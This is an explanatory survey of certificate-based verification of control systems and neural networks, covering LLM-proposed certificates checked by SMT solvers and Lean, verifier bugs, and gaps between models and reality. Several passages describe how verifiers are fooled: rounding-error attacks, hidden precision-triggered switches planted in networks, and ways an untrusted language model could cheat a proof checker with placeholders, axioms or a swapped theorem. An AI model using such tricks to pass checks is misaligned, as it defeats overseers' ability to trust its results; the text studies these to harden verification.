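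The pendulum's gravity term is a sine, which makes checking harder still. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) restates the known result that once formulas about real numbers may include sine, no algorithm can decide in general whether any values satisfy them. Sine is zero at evenly spaced points, so a formula can use it to pick out the whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide in general whether equations in whole numbers have solutions. In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) confine the variables to a bounded region and allow a small tolerance. Their procedures always reach an answer, but, as with dReal, a reported violation may be only a near miss.

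These results are about the worst case. Ahmadi and Parrilo caution that a hardness theorem implies only that hard cases exist once there are enough variables, often without exhibiting one or showing that any occur at sizes engineers care about. *Reluplex* proved several properties of 300-unit networks, because its solver needs to guess a unit's mode only occasionally. The pendulum check took a few lines of algebra, even with the sine term. So the theorems rule out a checker that is fast and decisive on every system, but a checker could still work on the systems people build.

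One way to get such a checker is to restrict what it accepts. Ahmadi and Parrilo describe a popular method that requires both V and the rate at which V falls to be sums of squares of polynomials. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the method accepts only certificates that can be verified by the kind of rewriting used in the hand example. For a fixed degree, computers can then search for V efficiently by convex optimization, but the method misses some valid certificates. Ahmadi and Parrilo give a system with a polynomial Lyapunov function that the method cannot find when limited to polynomials of the same degree.

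### What a certificate still buys

Even a difficult check may be much easier than the original question. For example, stability is a claim about entire trajectories, which never end. Given a Lyapunov function, the verifier only has to examine each state and the direction in which the system moves from it.

Not every certificate saves work in this way. Namjoshi and Zuck mention that a number of steps can certify that a program halts, because a checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it does. But this check repeats the whole computation, so it takes as much work as running the program without a certificate. A ranking function, such as the remainder in Euclid's procedure, takes far less work to check because one short argument covers runs of every length.

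*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to computer chip designs. In a small worked example, a controller fills a buffer from zero packets to seven, empties it, and starts again. One property to prove is that the buffer always becomes full again. The certificate is a tiny network whose output is one plus the number of steps until the buffer is next full: 8 when it is empty, 1 when it is full, and 14 one step later. The verifier checks that this number falls at every step that starts with the buffer not full. If the buffer eventually stopped filling up, the number would have to fall forever, which a positive whole number cannot do.

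Without a certificate, questions of this kind are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most researchers believe, much harder problems. A certificate reduces the solver's task to looking for a single bad step. This illustrates Giacobbe's principle that checking is simpler than finding. On 194 verification tasks with a limit of five hours each, the method of Giacobbe and colleagues completed 180. The better of two commercial tools completed 156, and two academic tools completed 117 and 57.

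The claim that checking is easier than finding may compare checking a certificate with guessing a good one, or with settling the question without any certificate. The chip results support the second comparison and count against the first. Giacobbe and colleagues report that training the network took less time than checking it on 97% of the tasks, and was at least ten times faster on 46%. Training usually finished within five minutes, and the first network to fit the sampled data was nearly always valid, with only four tasks needing retraining on a counterexample. Training was faster because the learner only has to produce a function that works on its samples, while the verifier has to establish that the function works everywhere.

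The learner's one conspicuous failure was on the ten tasks based on a video display controller. Gradient descent got stuck within minutes and never produced a candidate that fitted even its training samples, while the commercial tool solved all ten tasks. An easily checked certificate is therefore no use if the learner can't find one, and more time would probably not have helped here.

### Certifying a system and certifying an answer

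So far the certificates have covered everything a system might do. Certifying a single answer is often much easier. Namjoshi and Zuck call a program *self-certifying* if it supplies a certificate with its output every time it runs, and they illustrate this with sorting.

A sorted list must be in order and contain the same items as the original. A checker can confirm the order in one pass. Comparing the items is about as difficult as sorting them, unless the sorting program also reports where each one came from. Given 30, 10, 20, a self-certifying program returns 10, 20, 30 with the positions 2, 3, 1. The checker confirms that the second item of the original was 10, the third was 20 and the first was 30, and marks each position as it goes. If a faulty program returns 10, 10, 30, it has to cite position 2 twice, and the checker finds that position already marked. The checking time grows only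 in proportion to the length of the list.

The input is fixed here, so the "for every x" no longer applies, and checking the output is like checking a finished sudoku. One short checker, which Namjoshi and Zuck verified formally, works for every sorting program. In serious software too, certifying each result can take much less work than proving the whole program correct. They cite a 1,000-line component of a compiler, the kind of program that translates source code into machine instructions. A full proof of the component's correctness took about 10,000 lines and more than a person-year of expert work. Making it certify each translation took 200 extra lines, and the whole implementation took three person-weeks.

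The guarantee covers only the runs that happen, and some of those may fail to produce a usable answer. *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers*, an essay by a specialist in formal verification, compares a certificate to a tax return, which draws on a small part of the tax code and is therefore easy to audit even if working out the best return was hard. But when a certificate fails its check, the user is left without an answer, much as if the program had crashed. This may be tolerable for a compiler, but not in the essay's example of an aircraft in difficult weather, whose controller has to act immediately and may have no safe default. A certificate that covers every state avoids this problem because the engineers deal with any failure before take-off.

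The two approaches can be combined for an AI system that produces designs or software. In neural certificate synthesis, nobody certifies the learner, but each controller it proposes needs a certificate covering every state in a region. People could likewise require a proof for each program that a powerful AI system writes. The outputs of an assistant that acts directly in the world are its actions, and certifying those one at a time runs into the same problem as with the aircraft.

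### A language model as the learner

*LLM2Cert*, from October 2026, is a good test of the argument because its learner is a general-purpose language model. It gives GPT-5.6 the equations of a system and a task, and the model proposes a certificate as an ordinary formula, with a controller if the system needs one. The method splits the claim into separate conditions and tests each on a few thousand sampled states to reject bad candidates quickly. It then sends most conditions to SMT solvers, which have 30 seconds for each. Conditions that the solvers cannot express or settle go to Lean, along with some that look unsuitable for solvers from the start. The model writes a proof in Lean, and Lean's small core program checks every step. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the model, which may propose up to five candidates within 40 minutes.

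One of its systems has two variables:

- x₁ changes at the rate x₂ + u₀
- x₂ changes at the rate −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

The controller chooses u₀ and u₁, each between −1 and 1. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The language model proposed the controls u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), and the barrier function W = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 and negative outside it. Its first reply failed only because it wrote "B =" in front of the formula, and the program reading the reply accepted only the formula itself.

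This is a proof of safety if four conditions hold, and three of them are easy to check. The control values always lie between −½ and ½, so they stay within the limits. W is at least 0.64 wherever the system can start. The unsafe disc comes no closer to the origin than about 1.83, so W is negative throughout it. SMT solvers confirmed all three.

The remaining condition is that W must be rising everywhere on the circle itself, so that the system turns back whenever it reaches the edge. Its rate of change is

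W′ = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

Two of the four solvers do not handle cosines. A third does, but it needs bounds on the variables, and the problem's stated domain was the whole plane. The fourth ran out of time. The proof is short. On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so neither denominator is more than 2, and the first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂², which is 1. The product x₁x₂ lies between −½ and ½, and its multiplier's absolute value is at most 1.4, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative, so W′ is at least 0.3. The language model found this argument but needed three attempts to write it in Lean. It first got the name of a standard lemma wrong, then used the right lemma with the wrong syntax.

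### When the checker is the bottleneck

In *LLM2Cert*, the full loop certified 81 of 105 systems. Of those, 63 needed no feedback, and this count stands in for the result of a single proposal, which was not tested in a separate run. Feedback therefore accounts for the other 18, though in some of them it led to a better proof of the same certificate rather than a better certificate. Separate runs with feedback but only one kind of checker certified just 57 systems with SMT solvers and 60 with Lean, so on these systems adding a second kind of checker helped more than adding feedback.

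The clearest evidence comes from a later test. *LLM2Cert* kept the 81 successful certificates fixed and changed only the checker, allowing up to 900 seconds for each condition.

| Checker | Polynomial systems (41) | Other systems (40) | All (81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers alone | 41 | 18 | 59 |
| Lean alone | 30 | 34 | 64 |
| Both, chosen for each condition | 41 | 40 | 81 |

All these certificates are valid, so each failure in the table is a failure of checking. The solvers failed to confirm 22 of them, and raising the time limit from 30 seconds to 900 only increased the number confirmed from 58 to 59. How hard a certificate is to check also depends on the checker. Lean did much better than the solvers on systems with functions such as cosine, but it took nearly ten minutes on average to confirm a certificate, while the solvers took about four seconds. It also failed on 11 polynomial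 systems that the solvers handled easily.

The quality of feedback mattered for proofs as it did for counterexamples. *LLM2Cert* took 26 conditions whose first Lean proof had failed and had the language model try again with different feedback. Told only that the proof had failed, the model repaired 1. With Lean's raw error messages it repaired 17, and with messages organized to show the kind of error, its location and what remained to be proved, it repaired 21. The sample somewhat favours the organized messages because it comes only from systems where they had already led to at least one repair, but that can't explain the jump from 1 to 17 with raw messages.

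Of the 24 failures, 18 happened while Lean was checking a candidate, usually because time ran out. In the other six, the language model never produced a usable candidate in time. At least three of the 18 involved a wrong candidate, so slow checking does not explain all of them. For the rest, nobody knows whether the certificate was valid.

Lean restores much of the asymmetry that the oversight argument needs by splitting the check into finding a proof and confirming its steps. Finding a proof that the conditions hold at every state can be as hard as finding the certificate was, but confirming that each step follows from the earlier ones is routine, however clever the proof is. *LLM2Cert* leaves the search for a proof to the same untrusted model that proposed the certificate, and trusts only the program that confirms the steps. An overseer who asks an AI system for only a certificate may be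 left with a proof search that is beyond them. If they also ask for the proof, they only have to check a finite list of steps, but they must reject correct results that the AI system could not prove.

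## What makes a verifier's approval sound

A verifier's approval shows that a system is safe only if four things are true. The conditions on the certificate must imply safety. The verifier's finite set of checks must cover every state. The conditions must hold exactly, not just within a tolerance or rounding error. The verifier's own code must also be correct.

### From conditions to a probability

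Suppose a cart moves along a track with numbered positions. At each step it moves down one position with probability 4/5 and up one with probability 1/5. It starts at position 1 and is meant to reach position 0, but it falls off the end if it reaches position 4. The claim to certify is that the cart reaches 0 without falling, with probability at least 0.95.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, survey certificates for claims of this kind, called *reach-avoid supermartingales*. For a required probability p, the certificate is a function V that meets four conditions:

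- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 wherever the system can start.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed amount ε.

With p = 0.95, the danger level 1/(1 − p) is 20. For the cart, let V be 3ⁿ⁻¹ at position n, so V is 1/3 at the target, 1 at the start, 3 and 9 at positions 2 and 3, and 27 at the drop. One step triples V with probability 1/5 and divides it by 3 with probability 4/5, so the expected value of V after a step is 13/15 of its current value. V is at least 1 at positions 1, 2 and 3, so it falls by at least 2/15 on average from each of them, and all four conditions hold.

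The proof treats V as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with at most 1, cannot go into debt, plays a game that loses money on average, and stops on reaching 20. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 1 in 20, the gambler would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a losing game. The system cannot enter an unsafe state without V reaching the danger level of 20, so the chance that it ever enters one is also at most 1 in 20.

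The fixed loss ε rules out the remaining possibility, that the cart wanders forever without falling or arriving. V starts at 1 or less, falls by at least ε per step on average, and never drops below zero, so the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε, or 7.5 for the cart. Chatterjee and colleagues note that only this half of the argument needs the strict loss. If V merely does not rise on average, it still proves that the system probably avoids danger, but not that it arrives.

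The result is a bound, and it can be loose. The cart's actual chance of falling before it reaches the target is 3 in 255, or about 1.2%.

*The Treachery of Certificates* (Neustroev, 2026) argues that the proof needs more than the function V, which is not itself a supermartingale. The proof concerns the random process formed by the value of V along a trajectory. This process is a supermartingale only if we hold its value fixed once the system reaches the target or the danger level, because the four conditions don't limit how V changes after that.

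Suppose somebody carries the cart back to position 3 each time it reaches the target. V then jumps from 1/3 to 9 but still meets all four conditions, because none of them restricts what happens after arrival. From position 3, the cart falls before it gets back to the target about a quarter of the time, so if this continues, it will almost surely fall eventually. The certificate and its guarantee are still valid, but the guarantee covers only the period up to the first arrival. It does not mean that the cart is 95% safe in general.

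According to Neustroev, the proof needs V, the dynamics, an account of what is known at each moment, and a rule for when to stop. The stopping rule is partly a matter of choice. One can stop when V reaches the danger level or when the system enters an unsafe state, and the same V supports either proof.

A computer can also check the proof of the rule itself. *LLM2Cert* supplies such a proof in Lean for each of its rules on stability and safety in systems without randomness. The inference from conditions to property is probably the most reliable step in the argument, as long as users read the theorem's conclusion as carefully as its conditions.

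### From grid points to every state

For the cart, the verifier has to check only three positions to confirm that V falls on average. A drone's position and speed vary continuously, and when its certificate is a neural network, there is usually no known formula for the expected value of V after a gust of wind. So Chatterjee and colleagues cannot simply pass the condition to an SMT solver.

Their verifier computes an upper limit on the expected value instead. It divides the possible disturbances into small cells, finds the largest value V could take after a disturbance in each cell, and takes a weighted average of these values. The weights should be the cells' probabilities, but the formula Chatterjee and colleagues print uses the cells' volumes, which equal the probabilities only when the disturbance is spread evenly over a region of volume one. For a disturbance spread evenly between 0 and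 ½, the printed formula would give an upper limit of ½ for a function that always equals 1. This is probably a slip in the write-up and is easy to correct, but a program that used the printed formula for such a disturbance could approve invalid certificates.

The verifier can evaluate this limit at only finitely many states, so it lays a grid over the state space and demands more at the grid points than the theorem does. How much more depends on how steep the functions involved can be. A *Lipschitz constant* L of a function limits its steepness: moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L times d. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be such constants for the certificate, the controller and the dynamics, and make the grid fine enough that every state x lies within a distance τ of some grid point g. Then:

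- The controller's actions at x and g differ by at most L_π·τ.
- State and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1)·τ, so under the same disturbance the next states differ by at most L_f(L_π + 1)·τ.
- The values of V at those next states differ by at most L_V·L_f(L_π + 1)·τ, and so do the expected values.
- V at x itself may be lower than V at g by up to L_V·τ.

In the worst case, these differences add up to τK, where K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1). The verifier therefore requires the expected value of V to drop by more than τK at each grid point. A drop that large at g guarantees some drop at x. Because the grid is finite, the drops exceed τK by some minimum amount, and this amount serves as ε for the whole space.

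Suppose L_V is 2, L_π is 3, L_f is 1.5 and τ is 0.01. Then K is 14 and the margin is 0.14, so a certificate that drops by 0.2 at every grid point passes. If the true value of L_f is 3, K should have been 26 and the margin 0.26. Between grid points, V could then rise by as much as 0.06 per step, and the verifier would still approve the certificate because it checks the decrease only at grid points.

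The verifier cannot detect this mistake. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) takes L_f as given and computes only the constants of the two networks, as do Chatterjee and colleagues. An underestimate of L_f makes the approval unsound, while an overestimate only makes certificates harder to approve. Engineers who have the equations of motion can calculate a safe value by bounding their derivatives. For those who have only measurements, the steepest slope in the data is not a safe estimate because, apart from the effect of noise, it can never exceed the true constant and may fall below it. The results of Hsieh and colleagues for systems without known equations also rely on a supplied bound of this kind.

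A grid point may fail the check only because the margin is too large. The verifier can then divide the neighbouring cells more finely, which reduces τ and therefore the margin. If the condition fails even without a margin, the verifier reports a counterexample. The learner's loss also helps by penalizing steep networks, which need a larger margin or a finer grid.

The other conditions are simpler to extend to every state. The network's last operation always gives a positive number, so the verifier doesn't need to check that V is nonnegative. For the starting and unsafe states, the verifier uses *bound propagation*, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. For example, if inputs a and b each lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, and a ReLU unit that receives it outputs something between 0 and 2. Carrying such limits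 through every layer gives a range for V over a cell. The range may be so wide that the verifier rejects a valid certificate, but if the arithmetic is right, it contains the value of V at every state in the cell.

### Conditions that nearly hold

dReal can return two answers, and only "no violation" is a proof. The other, *δ-satisfiable*, may mean only that some state comes within the tolerance δ of a violation, so it neither confirms nor refutes the certificate.

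For any certificate, V′ must approach zero as the system comes to rest, so some states near the origin always have a V′ within the solver's tolerance of zero. In the example worked by hand earlier, the valid certificate has V′ = −2(x − 2y)² − 2y². At the state (0.01, 0) this is −0.0002, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.001 may report a possible violation there. This is a second reason, besides rounding, to leave a small region around the origin out of the check, as Chang and colleagues did. In this example, a disc of radius 0.06 would be enough, since V′ is below −0.001 everywhere outside it.

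The proof then shows only that each trajectory ends up in the smallest level set of V = x² + 5y² that contains the disc, and stays there, because V falls everywhere outside the disc. That set extends about 0.13 from the origin. The proof doesn't rule out the system circling forever inside it without settling.

Some tools also replace functions such as sine with Taylor polynomials, which can change the answer a great deal if nobody bounds the error. The usual cubic approximation to sin θ is θ − θ³/6. For a pendulum balanced upright, where θ is π and gravity exerts no turning force, it gives about −2 instead of 0. A stability proof that used this approximation over the full circle would apply to a system in which gravity acts quite differently.

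*LLM2Cert* measured how much such allowances matter by running five earlier methods on the 51 systems in its benchmark that they could handle, then rechecking their certificates against the stricter original conditions. Abate helped develop one of the five methods, FOSSIL 2.0, and is also an author of *LLM2Cert*. At least one method succeeded on 19 of the 51 systems under its own conditions, and 11 of those 19 successes passed the recheck.

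| Method | Systems tried | Approved under its own conditions | Still approved under strict conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial search with Z3 | 8 | 0 | – |
| FOSSIL 2.0 | 49 | 8 | 5 |
| Neural barrier functions with bound propagation | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning of formulas | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| SynNLF (polynomial networks with sums of squares) | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| At least one method | 51 | 19 | 11 |

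The recheck established that more than two in five of the earlier successes lacked a proof of the textbook conditions. The eight certificates lost in the recheck are not necessarily false. In four cases the solver returned δ-satisfiable, which is inconclusive. The other four came from SynNLF, which relies on the sum-of-squares test, and that test rejects some valid certificates. Comparing tools by the number of systems they "verify" requires knowing which conditions each tool used.

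### Rounding errors and deployed networks

A proof about a neural network usually treats its weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, and 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right, gives 0. With 64-bit numbers the same sum gives 1. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 also gives 1, even with 32-bit numbers.

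Rounding of this kind has produced false claims of safety. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked the verifier MIPVerify on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs. For a given image, the verifier either proves that no small change to the pixels can alter the label or produces such a change. Jia and Rinard dimmed each image to a level where the verifier still approved it but rejected a copy whose brightness differed by about one part in ten million. They then used the verifier to find the altered image within the allowed range that was closest to being mislabelled, and added tiny random changes until rounding error made the network give the wrong label.

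Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images per classifier, running each network with five different implementations of the same mathematics, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, the network mislabelled an image even though the verifier had ruled out that error. Of these, 32 came from a single implementation, which uses a faster but less accurate method of multiplication. The result shows that somebody looking for a false approval can find one, but it does not mean that a quarter of verified claims are false, since the images were chosen to be at the very edge of safety.

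CROWN, a looser verifier that uses bound propagation, resisted this attack. It approved 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, because its estimates were too coarse to approve anything so close to the edge. Jia and Rinard did defeat CROWN when they were free to design the network. They built one with a unit that stays off in exact arithmetic but that rounding error sometimes switches on. Later layers can multiply the unit's tiny signal by ten million. An obvious remedy is to verify a slightly wider range of changes than one intends to claim. This protects against small errors, but it fails against this attack because an adversary who controls the network can amplify them.

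More careful arithmetic in the verifier does not solve the problem either. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as a real-valued function, from practical soundness, which concerns what the network does on the computer that runs it. A verifier with perfect arithmetic would prove facts about the real-valued function, but the deployed network is a different function, and on parallel hardware the order of its additions may vary from run to run.

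They demonstrated the gap by inserting hidden switches into a digit classifier. Each switch is a unit that computes a sum like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and reverses the network's behaviour depending on the result. With a switch triggered by 32-bit precision, the classifier was right 98.11% of the time on a 64-bit system and 0.11% of the time on a 32-bit one. Other switches respond to the order of addition. A classifier with one of these failed almost completely on a graphics processor when it processed images one at a time, but worked normally on the same processor when it processed ten at once.

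Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups that are sound in theory. All ten missed the switch that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of addition. Six missed the intermediate one, and none missed the easiest. No computing environment in the tests triggered the hardest switch, but Szász and colleagues reasonably argue that a sound verifier must still allow for every order of addition, because engineers seldom know all the orders their hardware might use. The precision switch operates on ordinary computers, so approving a network that contains it cannot be defended as harmless.

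Neural certificates are partly protected from rounding error, since V is used only in the proof and doesn't have to run on the machine, but the controller does. If the controller's rounding error is at most e, the next state shifts by at most L_f·e and V by at most L_V·L_f·e, and engineers can add that amount to the margin τK. This works when they have a trustworthy value for e. A controller from an untrusted source might contain a switch like those above, and then no small value of e is correct.

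The more complete remedies make the proof match the computation that actually runs. Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation becomes practically sound if the network always adds in the same order and the verifier matches its order, precision and rounding exactly. Changing the hardware or the software library may then invalidate the proof. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and signals to coarsely spaced values, so that every implementation rounds to the same answer. Engineers who follow either suggestion give up some speed or flexibility.

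### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier may follow a sound method and still contain programming errors. These are hard to find because a false approval looks like a true one. If one tool reports that a network has no counterexample and no other tool can find one, either the first tool is better than the rest or it is wrong. In the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual contest for neural network verifiers, a tool called Marabou reported complete success on a set of image networks for which no entrant had found a counterexample. The organizers later established that problems in Marabou's use of an outside solver had made its results unsound.

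Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a test of verifiers in which the right answers are known. They trained 26 small networks to classify correctly almost everywhere but misclassify certain points chosen in advance. The training rewarded each network for misclassifying each planted point by only a slight margin and for resisting attacks everywhere else. They then attacked the networks much harder than verifiers normally do and kept only the planted failures that the attacks missed. This left 206 hidden counterexamples, and any verifier that approves one of those cases has a bug.

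Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, and three gave false approvals. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 on three networks, and nobody has established why. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN failed on the same two networks. Both computed bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which treated any layer that averages patches of an image as if it always moved by exactly one patch width at a time. On networks where the patches overlapped or left gaps, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues supplied the examples.

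The agreement between two leading verifiers was therefore weak evidence that either was right. Cross-checking provides much stronger evidence when the tools share no code, and comparing several AI graders built on one model is likely to have the same problem. The fourth verifier, PyRAT, approved none of the false cases, but it found none of the counterexamples either. A test like this can expose bugs, but a verifier that passes may still have some.

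VNN-COMP has since made its rules stricter. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of the hidden-counterexample test in which every case had a counterexample. This version lacked a safeguard used by Zhou and colleagues, who had mixed such cases with ordinary ones so that developers could not assume the answer.

The 2026 neural network verification contest awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one, so a tool would gain by guessing only if it was right more than 15 times in 16. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers settle disagreements between tools. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it. Earlier contests accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted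 region, so one tool could prove a network safe while another received credit for a counterexample, and both answers counted as correct. The organizers now require the input to lie exactly within the region. An input whose output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but it cannot count against a tool that called the network safe.

Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result counted as an incorrect answer or a missing counterexample. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955, NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had 1 and solved 3,164 cases. The category includes both false approvals and reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample, so it probably overstates the number of dangerous mistakes. It may also miss some false approvals, since they go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

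Vibecheck took second place in the contest with no recorded errors. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote it at a person's direction. If AI systems write the verifiers as well as the systems under test, people may have read neither closely. A clean contest record gives some reassurance, but a proof would give more. Ladner and colleagues list as a long-term goal requiring every tool to supply a proof when it reports that no counterexample exists.

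### Proofs that a simpler program can check

A verifier that exports a proof no longer has to be trusted, because a much simpler program can check its work. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, shows what such a proof can contain. Once each ReLU unit is fixed as on or off, the network and the claimed violation become a list of linear inequalities. A set of nonnegative multipliers proves that no input satisfies them all if the weighted sum of the inequalities is a contradiction.

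Suppose a network with one unit computes y = ReLU(x) − x for x between −1 and 1, and the claim is that y stays below 2. If the unit is off, y = −x, so a violation would need x ≤ −2. The permitted range gives −x ≤ 1. Adding these two inequalities, each with multiplier 1, gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no violation is possible in this case. If the unit is on, y = 0, and a violation would need 2 ≤ 0, which is also false. The two cases cover every input, so the claim is proved.

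The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the number left on the right is below zero. It uses exact fractions, so there is no rounding error. A proof that passes is valid even if the solver that found the multipliers used floating-point arithmetic or had bugs. Gokavarapu also proves that if the inequalities have d variables, at most d + 1 multipliers need to be nonzero. Someone must still check that the inequalities describe the network correctly and that the cases cover every possibility. The proof also applies only to the real-valued network, so it doesn't rule out the hidden switches of Szász and colleagues.

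Proof assistants such as Lean apply the same idea to mathematics in general. A small *kernel* checks every step of a proof, and only the kernel has to be correct. The software that helps find the proof lies outside it. An untrusted language model has a few other ways to cheat. Lean lets users mark a gap with a placeholder or declare a convenient statement as an axiom, so *LLM2Cert* rejects any proof that contains a placeholder or a non-standard axiom. It also lets the model write only the body of the proof, so the model cannot replace the theorem with an easier one.

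Most of the guarantees in *LLM2Cert*, however, lack this protection. Its 81 successful certificates involved 296 conditions, of which SMT solvers settled 253 and only 43 went to Lean. For the 253, the evidence is the result from a large, complicated program, with no proof for the kernel to check. These solvers are widely used and probably reliable, but the same was true of α,β-CROWN, so their results could still be wrong.

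The same division appears in systems that join a proof assistant to a specialized neural network verifier. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, consider a car that a neural network must keep on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. They split the safety claim into two parts:

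- Whenever the latest two sensor readings are both between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's output plus twice the new reading minus the old one lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25.
- Any controller with that property keeps the car on the road forever.

The first part concerns only the network and suits a specialized verifier. The second needs an argument that covers unlimited time, which people can construct in a proof assistant without considering the network's weights. An earlier project divided the work this way, but its researchers joined the two results by hand, so a mismatch between the two versions of the network's property could have gone unnoticed. Daggitt and colleagues use a language called Vehicle, in which engineers state the property once. Vehicle then translates it for the verifier and for any of four proof assistants.

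This removes one source of error, but the kernel itself checks only the second part, the argument about the road, while the first part comes from the outside verifier. Unless that verifier also exports a proof the proof assistant can check, a bug like the one in auto_LiRPA could leave the car without any guarantee, even if the kernel had confirmed every step of the argument about the road.

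## Whether the proved statement is the right one

A verifier with a correct proof rule, exact arithmetic and no bugs can still approve a system that hurts somebody, because its proof is about a formal statement that people wrote. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. Approval means that the modelled system has the stated property in the modelled environment. Anyone who relies on that approval also assumes that the models match the real system and environment, and that the property is the one they care about.

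### How a valid proof can miss

A valid proof can lead to a false conclusion about a real system if its model differs from the world. This difference is the *model gap*. The energy argument at the start showed that a pendulum with energy below 1 never reaches a shelf at the height of its pivot, but it assumed that only gravity and friction act on the weight. A vibrating ceiling could add energy to the pendulum, as small, well-timed pushes do for a child on a swing, and the weight could then hit the shelf even though the proof is valid.

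The *specification gap* is the difference between a formal property and what people want. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must keep a minimum distance from every other object while it is moving. As they note, this is straightforward to specify, at least compared with other formal properties. But a car that never leaves the garage satisfies it. So does a car that stops in the fast lane of an empty motorway and stays there, because the property applies only to a moving car. Engineers could forbid stopping in a traffic lane, but then the car could not stop for a tree that has fallen across the road.

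The *deployment gap* is a difference between the system that engineers verified and the one that runs. Suppose a controller brings a cart to position 0 by setting its speed to −30 times its position x. With V = x², the rate of change of V is −60x², so V is a valid Lyapunov function, which proves that the cart converges to 0. The proof assumes that the controller adjusts the speed continuously. If the real computer updates the speed ten times a second and holds it in between, a cart at position 1 gets a speed of −30 and is at −2 a tenth of a second later. The next updates take it to 4, then −8, then 16, so the cart moves farther from 0 each time even though the controller uses the same formula as the proof. With 60 updates a second, each update would halve the distance to 0.

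The deployment gap is usually the easiest to close, because engineers built both sides of it. They can model the updates explicitly and verify the system that includes them. They also have to make sure nobody retrains the controller afterwards. This gets harder when a proof passes between organizations. Ammann points out that a party who did not do the verification needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in front of them.

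To address the specification gap, Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system rather than its learned components. Nobody can formally define what distinguishes a person from other objects in a camera image, so they would not try to specify the car's recognition module exactly. The distance rule applies to the car as a whole and does not mention recognition. This is good advice, although the car stopped in the fast lane shows that rules for whole systems must be written just as carefully.

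Seshia and colleagues argue that the model gap is harder to close for AI-based systems than for traditional targets of verification, such as chips. Engineers verifying a chip know which signals can reach it, and they can let the modelled environment send any sequence of them. This is safe even though some sequences will never occur, because a proof that holds for every sequence also holds for those that do occur. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, engineers may not even be able to list the variables that matter. If the model lets other drivers do anything, one of them can always swerve into the car, so the verifier returns endless counterexamples that no real driver would produce. Engineers can instead learn a model of drivers from data, but its accuracy then depends on the data and on the features somebody chose to record.

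Seshia and colleagues suggest looking for assumptions that are strong enough for the proof and that the system can check while it runs, though they had extracted checkable assumptions only in simple cases. The car in a crosswind that Daggitt and colleagues verified has assumptions of about the right form, which limit how fast the wind changes and how wrong the position sensor can be. But the car cannot use its position sensor to check the limit on that sensor's error. It would need another sensor, and some assumption about that one.

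### What survives a change in the dynamics

Sometimes people learn that their model of a system's dynamics is wrong after they have certified the system. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) works out how much of the guarantee still holds if the dynamics have changed only in a known set of states. It assumes nothing about the change, which could be that a floor has become slippery or that the robot stops dead on it.

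Lutz and colleagues start from the reach-avoid certificates described in the last section, where V is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state, and count entering the changed region as a failure. Let m be the lowest value V takes in that region. The dynamics outside the region are unchanged, so V still falls on average there and, by the gambler's argument, reaches m with probability at most 1/m. The new guarantee is therefore the smaller of p and 1 − 1/m. If m is below 1, no guarantee is left. They also prove that the same certificate cannot support a better guarantee without more information about the change, because in the worst case the system gets stuck as soon as it enters the region.

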